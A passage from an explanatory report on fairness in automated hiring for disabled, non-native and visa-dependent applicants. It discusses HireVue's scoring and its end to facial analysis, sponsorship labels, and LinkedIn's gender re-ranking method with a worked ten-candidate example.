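Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of whom are disabled. Thirty opt out of scoring, and 20 of those are disabled. A recruiter who guessed that an applicant without a score was disabled would be right two times in three, compared with one in ten for applicants in general.

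Asking for extra time may also show in an applicant's results. HireVue's sample notice warns applicants that they will skip the games if they ask for it, because the games have strict time limits. Their results would lack a part that other applicants' results include. D.K. was afraid to ask Intuit to waive the interview altogether because she thought asking would hurt her chances.

A platform could reduce this risk by showing all results in the same form. HireVue already recommends that employers see bands such as top, middle and bottom instead of numbers. A colleague could rate the recording and pass only the band to the hiring manager, who would not know whether a person or software had produced it.

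The employer could also send other applicants to human scoring at random. If it picked 170 of the remaining 970, about 14 would be disabled. About 34 of the 200 people without a software score, or 17%, would then be disabled, so a missing score would be much weaker evidence of disability. The extra ratings would take about 28 hours at ten minutes each. The employer could also score the same 170 recordings with the software and check whether the results match the human ratings.

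### What a platform should know about a disability

An employer needs some disability data to check its own results. The Institute for Employment Studies suggests tracking the percentage of shortlisted applicants who identify as disabled, which requires asking them. Storing the answers separately from the ranking model takes little effort and keeps them from influencing the scores.

Wellfound's *How do I update the optional Identity information in my profile?* describes three optional fields, for pronouns, gender and ethnicity, but none for disability. Wellfound does not display the gender and ethnicity answers on public profiles.

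According to a LinkedIn help page quoted by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2023), the company could use members' demographic answers to find qualified people who might diversify a recruiter's search results. LinkedIn did not share the answers directly with recruiters, and members could opt out.

The best argument for using disability data is that it could help people find suitable jobs. The bookkeeper, whose illness limits the use of her hands, might want payroll jobs that she can do entirely by keyboard. A platform that had only her diagnosis would have to infer this, and could easily steer her towards jobs it associates with disabled people.

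It would be better for a platform to ask a job seeker about working conditions, such as keyboard-only software, remote work or captioned meetings. The platform could use her answers to rank jobs for her but keep them out of the system that ranks her for recruiters. It should also let her switch the preferences off and see the full list of jobs. Her clicks on remote jobs could still influence what recruiters see.

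Some recruitment services are specifically for disabled or neurodivergent people. Evenbreak is a British job board for disabled people, and Mentra matches employers with neurodivergent job seekers, such as people who are autistic or have ADHD. An employer that recruits there has already shown some interest in hiring them. However, applying through such a service suggests to the employer that the applicant is disabled or neurodivergent, and the service can offer vacancies only from employers that use it. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare members' job offers with those of similar people who used only general job boards.

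### HireVue's end to facial analysis

HireVue's software once assigned traits to applicants based partly on their facial expressions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the company's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. About a year later, on January 12, 2021, HireVue announced the end of facial analysis (EPIC, 2021), which it had already stopped using in March 2020.

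SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that HireVue said its language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. The company also acknowledged the public outcry, but its main reason concerned prediction rather than harm to people whose faces move differently. By the same reasoning, a company could bring facial analysis back if it became more predictive, where the law allows it.

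After HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces, it still used their intonation and behaviour, according to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). By 2025 HireVue said that it scored only what applicants say, and ignored their faces, tone of voice, body language and surroundings.

On the day of the announcement, HireVue (2021) also released an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, which concluded that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." ORCAA had examined one assessment, for early-career candidates. Others in the auditing business objected to HireVue's use of the audit in its marketing, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue replied that the audit report was public and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case.

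The bias checks that HireVue described in 2025 cover gender, age and race or ethnicity, but not disability, so they cannot show whether disabled applicants' scores improved after the change. The change very probably helped people with conditions such as facial paralysis, but it did nothing for applicants whose speech the software transcribes badly.

### Interview languages and editable transcripts

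An employer could let applicants choose the language of an interview and test their English separately. A bookkeeper, for example, might explain a payroll correction in her first language, then answer a short pay query in English. This would suit jobs that need deep knowledge but only moderate English.

The simplest way to start is to have people who speak the applicant's language rate the interviews. Scoring them with software would require expert-rated interviews in each language, and the employer would have to check that a 4 out of 5 means the same in all of them. For now, applicants may have to negotiate language help with the employer. Tolan, in *Accessibility, accommodations, and alternative interview methods*, tells people using the interview platform Spark Hire to ask the employer for language assistance.

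With editable transcripts, an applicant would record her answer, correct any transcription errors while listening to the recording, and then submit the transcript for scoring. Some applicants would also improve their answers, so the platform could keep the original and edited transcripts and have a person listen to any passage where an edit changes the meaning.

Applicants whose speech the software transcribes least accurately would have the most to correct. In a 1,000-word interview, a 5% error rate means about 50 corrections, which is tedious but possible. At 50%, an applicant would have to make about 500, and typing the answers would be quicker. Editable transcripts therefore suit many non-native speakers better than people with severe speech disabilities.

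HireVue lets employers offer unlimited attempts at each question, and recommends that they do. This helps a candidate who forgets a word or what she was saying, but it helps less if the software keeps misrecognizing the same sound in her accent.

Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić argue for a more basic change, in which developers design speech recognition together with people who have atypical speech. They do not test this on a hiring platform. An employer choosing between vendors could at least ask whether people with atypical speech took part in testing.

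Separate scores for content and language are closer to existing practice. HireVue has a separate scoring model for each of 19 competencies, including communication and adaptability, and employers choose which to use and how much each counts. An employer hiring for payroll could leave communication out. That would not guarantee a fair score for adaptability, because weak English may also have lowered the expert ratings used to train the adaptability model. Correcting the English in a sample of answers and scoring them again, as suggested earlier, would show whether this had happened.

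### Sponsorship labels, filters and questions

A sponsorship label on a job advertisement would let applicants see whether the employer sponsors visas before they apply. The employer would choose one of three settings: it will sponsor, it will not, or it may for the right candidate. The label must describe what the employer offers rather than which applicants it wants, because an advertisement for H-1B holders only would risk the kind of case the Justice Department has been bringing.

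Public records could fill some gaps in information about visa sponsorship. The UK government publishes a register of employers licensed to sponsor workers, and the US Labor Department publishes data on employers' H-1B labour applications. These records show that an employer can sponsor workers or has tried to, but not that it will sponsor someone for a particular vacancy, so a platform should present them only as a hint.

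Hired gave its sponsorship filter to employers. A platform could instead let job seekers hide the jobs that are closed to them. The number of jobs left would depend heavily on how the filter treated unlabelled ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 payroll jobs offer sponsorship, 30 rule it out and 60 have no label. A bookkeeper who needs sponsorship would see 10 jobs if the filter showed only those that offer it, but 70 if it hid only those that rule it out.

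A platform would not have to show a candidate's work permission setting to employers, and should not use it to rank her. It could ask about work permission for each place where she wants to work, as Hired did, because someone may need sponsorship in the United States but not in the European Union.

A US employer could keep the two standard questions about work authorization and sponsorship on its application form. The form could then ask anyone who answers yes to sponsorship when they would first need it, as the University of Iowa advises. Refugees would not see this question because they don't need sponsorship.

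Someone should then read the answers before the system rejects anyone. If 120 of 1,000 applicants say they need sponsorship, checking them at two minutes each would take four hours. The employer should count how many of the filter's rejections the reviewer reverses, to see how often it removes the wrong people.

### How LinkedIn re-ranked ten candidates

The responses above mostly change what an applicant does or what an employer knows, but LinkedIn changed the order of its search results. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, by LinkedIn researchers (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), describes a method that keeps the proportions of men and women in the top results roughly the same as among all candidates who match a recruiter's search.

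Suppose a search finds six men and four women. The method works like this:

1. Calculate each group's share of the matching candidates, here 60% men and 40% women.
2. At each place in the list, multiply the number of places so far by each share. Round down for the group's minimum and up for its maximum. After three places, women's figure is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the list must contain at least one woman and at most two.
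3. If the next place would leave a group below its minimum, give that place to the group's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
4. Otherwise, choose the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

| Place | By score alone | Minimum number of women so far | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 95 | 0 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | Man, 93 | 0 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | Man, 91 | 1 | Woman, 87 |
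| 4 | Man, 88 | 1 | Man, 91 |
| 5 | Woman, 87 | 2 | Woman, 85 |
| 6 | Woman, 85 | 2 | Man, 88 |
| 7 | Man, 84 | 2 | Man, 84 |
| 8 | Man, 80 | 3 | Woman, 78 |
| 9 | Woman, 78 | 3 | Man, 80 |
| 10 | Woman, 75 | 4 | Woman, 75 |

A recruiter who opens the first five profiles now sees two women instead of one. The average score of those five falls only from 90.8 to 90.2, but the man with 88 points drops from fourth place to sixth and may miss an interview. The method does not test whether the original scores were unfair to the women, so it cannot show whether this change is unfair to him.

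LinkedIn tested re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 on a random half of hundreds of thousands of recruiter accounts. Results were representative in 95% of searches with re-ranking and 33% without it. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many, so LinkedIn introduced re-ranking for all recruiters. These are the company's own figures, and they don't cover hires. Monster did not correct for bias in the same way, according to MIT Technology Review (2021).

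*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) examined rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, collected without LinkedIn's help. In nearly every search where the researchers could see most of the matching candidates, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the matching candidates overall. The gap mostly disappeared by about the 75th to 100th place.

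Behzad and colleagues infer from the shrinking gap that LinkedIn probably still adjusts for gender, but that the adjustment works worst at the top of the results, where recruiters look first. When they repeated searches over five days, women dropped out of the first 25 and first 50 results more often than men, by about 7 percentage points.

The audit has limits. The researchers used a cheaper version of the product that hides distant contacts, and they inferred gender mainly from first names. Their most precise comparison with LinkedIn's 2019 results is based on 12 searches. Rounding makes exact balance impossible in the first few places, but a gap remained after they allowed for this.

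### Why re-ranking would do little for these applicants

To re-rank candidates, a platform has to know which group each person belongs to. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told it their race or ethnicity. LinkedIn estimates the rest from data such as surnames and locations, but only to measure bias across large groups. It deliberately avoids labelling individuals, so it cannot use these estimates to re-rank candidates.

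Disability is even harder to infer, because a surname and a postcode reveal almost nothing about it. Guessing first language or visa status from a name would misclassify many citizens. Asking people directly would be more accurate, but those who expect discrimination have good reason not to answer.

Small groups would gain little even with perfect data. If 2% of the matching candidates need sponsorship, the method's minimum number of them rounds down to zero until the 50th place. LinkedIn shows 25 candidates per page, so the method would not guarantee a place to any candidate who needs sponsorship until the last spot on the second page.

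Candidates can also belong to more than one group. Three yes-or-no traits (disability, non-native speaker, need for sponsorship) produce eight combinations, and LinkedIn's method is guaranteed to meet its minimums only for three groups or fewer. Geyik and colleagues describe a slower alternative that works for any number of groups, but it would still need the missing data. Re-ranking also cannot restore people whom a sponsorship filter has already removed from the search.

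### One applicant, several responses

One hypothetical applicant is a deaf software engineer who grew up in Brazil. His first language is Libras, Brazilian Sign Language. He learned American Sign Language at a US university, and he reads English well but makes mistakes when writing it. He has temporary permission to work and will need visa sponsorship in two years.

Sponsorship labels help job seekers who need both visa sponsorship and captioned meetings avoid applying for jobs they could not keep. Adding a filter for accessible workplaces could leave them with too few options. If 60 of 200 suitable jobs offer sponsorship, 40 mention captioned meetings and the two are unrelated, only about 12 will have both. Many employers that don't mention captions would probably provide them if asked, so these job seekers would do better to filter on sponsorship and raise captions later.

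A follow-up question on the application form lets a deaf applicant explain that he won't need visa sponsorship for two years, and a person reads his answer. A separate accommodation team should hear from him before the interview link arrives, so the person reading his visa answer doesn't need to know that he is deaf.

The standard video interview fails him completely, since he gives no spoken answer to transcribe. Captions would give him the questions but would not help him reply. Each way of replying has a drawback:

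- **Typed answers** avoid speech recognition, but a model may mark down his English. He needs separate scores for engineering and language.
- **An interpreter's voice** gives the software something to transcribe, but it would then be scoring the interpreter's wording. D.K. did not ask for an interpreter because, in her experience, the ones Intuit provided could not handle complex tax concepts. Software engineering could cause the same trouble.
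- **Signed answers** let him express himself best. They need a human rater who understands the language he signs, and they leave him without a software score.

For a deaf candidate, the best combination is probably a coding task with written instructions, followed by a live interview with an American Sign Language interpreter who knows the technical signs. Booking such an interpreter may take weeks. An employer that plans to enter the candidate in the next H-1B lottery has to register them in March, so a delay in February could make the candidate wait another year.

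Re-ranking could count a disabled candidate only if the platform recorded their disability. But they might be the only person in their group, so they would take the risk of disclosing it for almost no benefit. They are better off telling the accommodation team what they need and keeping their disability out of the ranking data.

The hardest conflict comes at the final decision. A US employer may usually refuse to sponsor him, but it may not reject him for being deaf. If it hasn't said whether it will sponsor a visa, it can reject him because he needs an interpreter and give the visa as the reason, and he would struggle to prove otherwise. An employer that promised sponsorship in the job advertisement could not use that excuse so easily.
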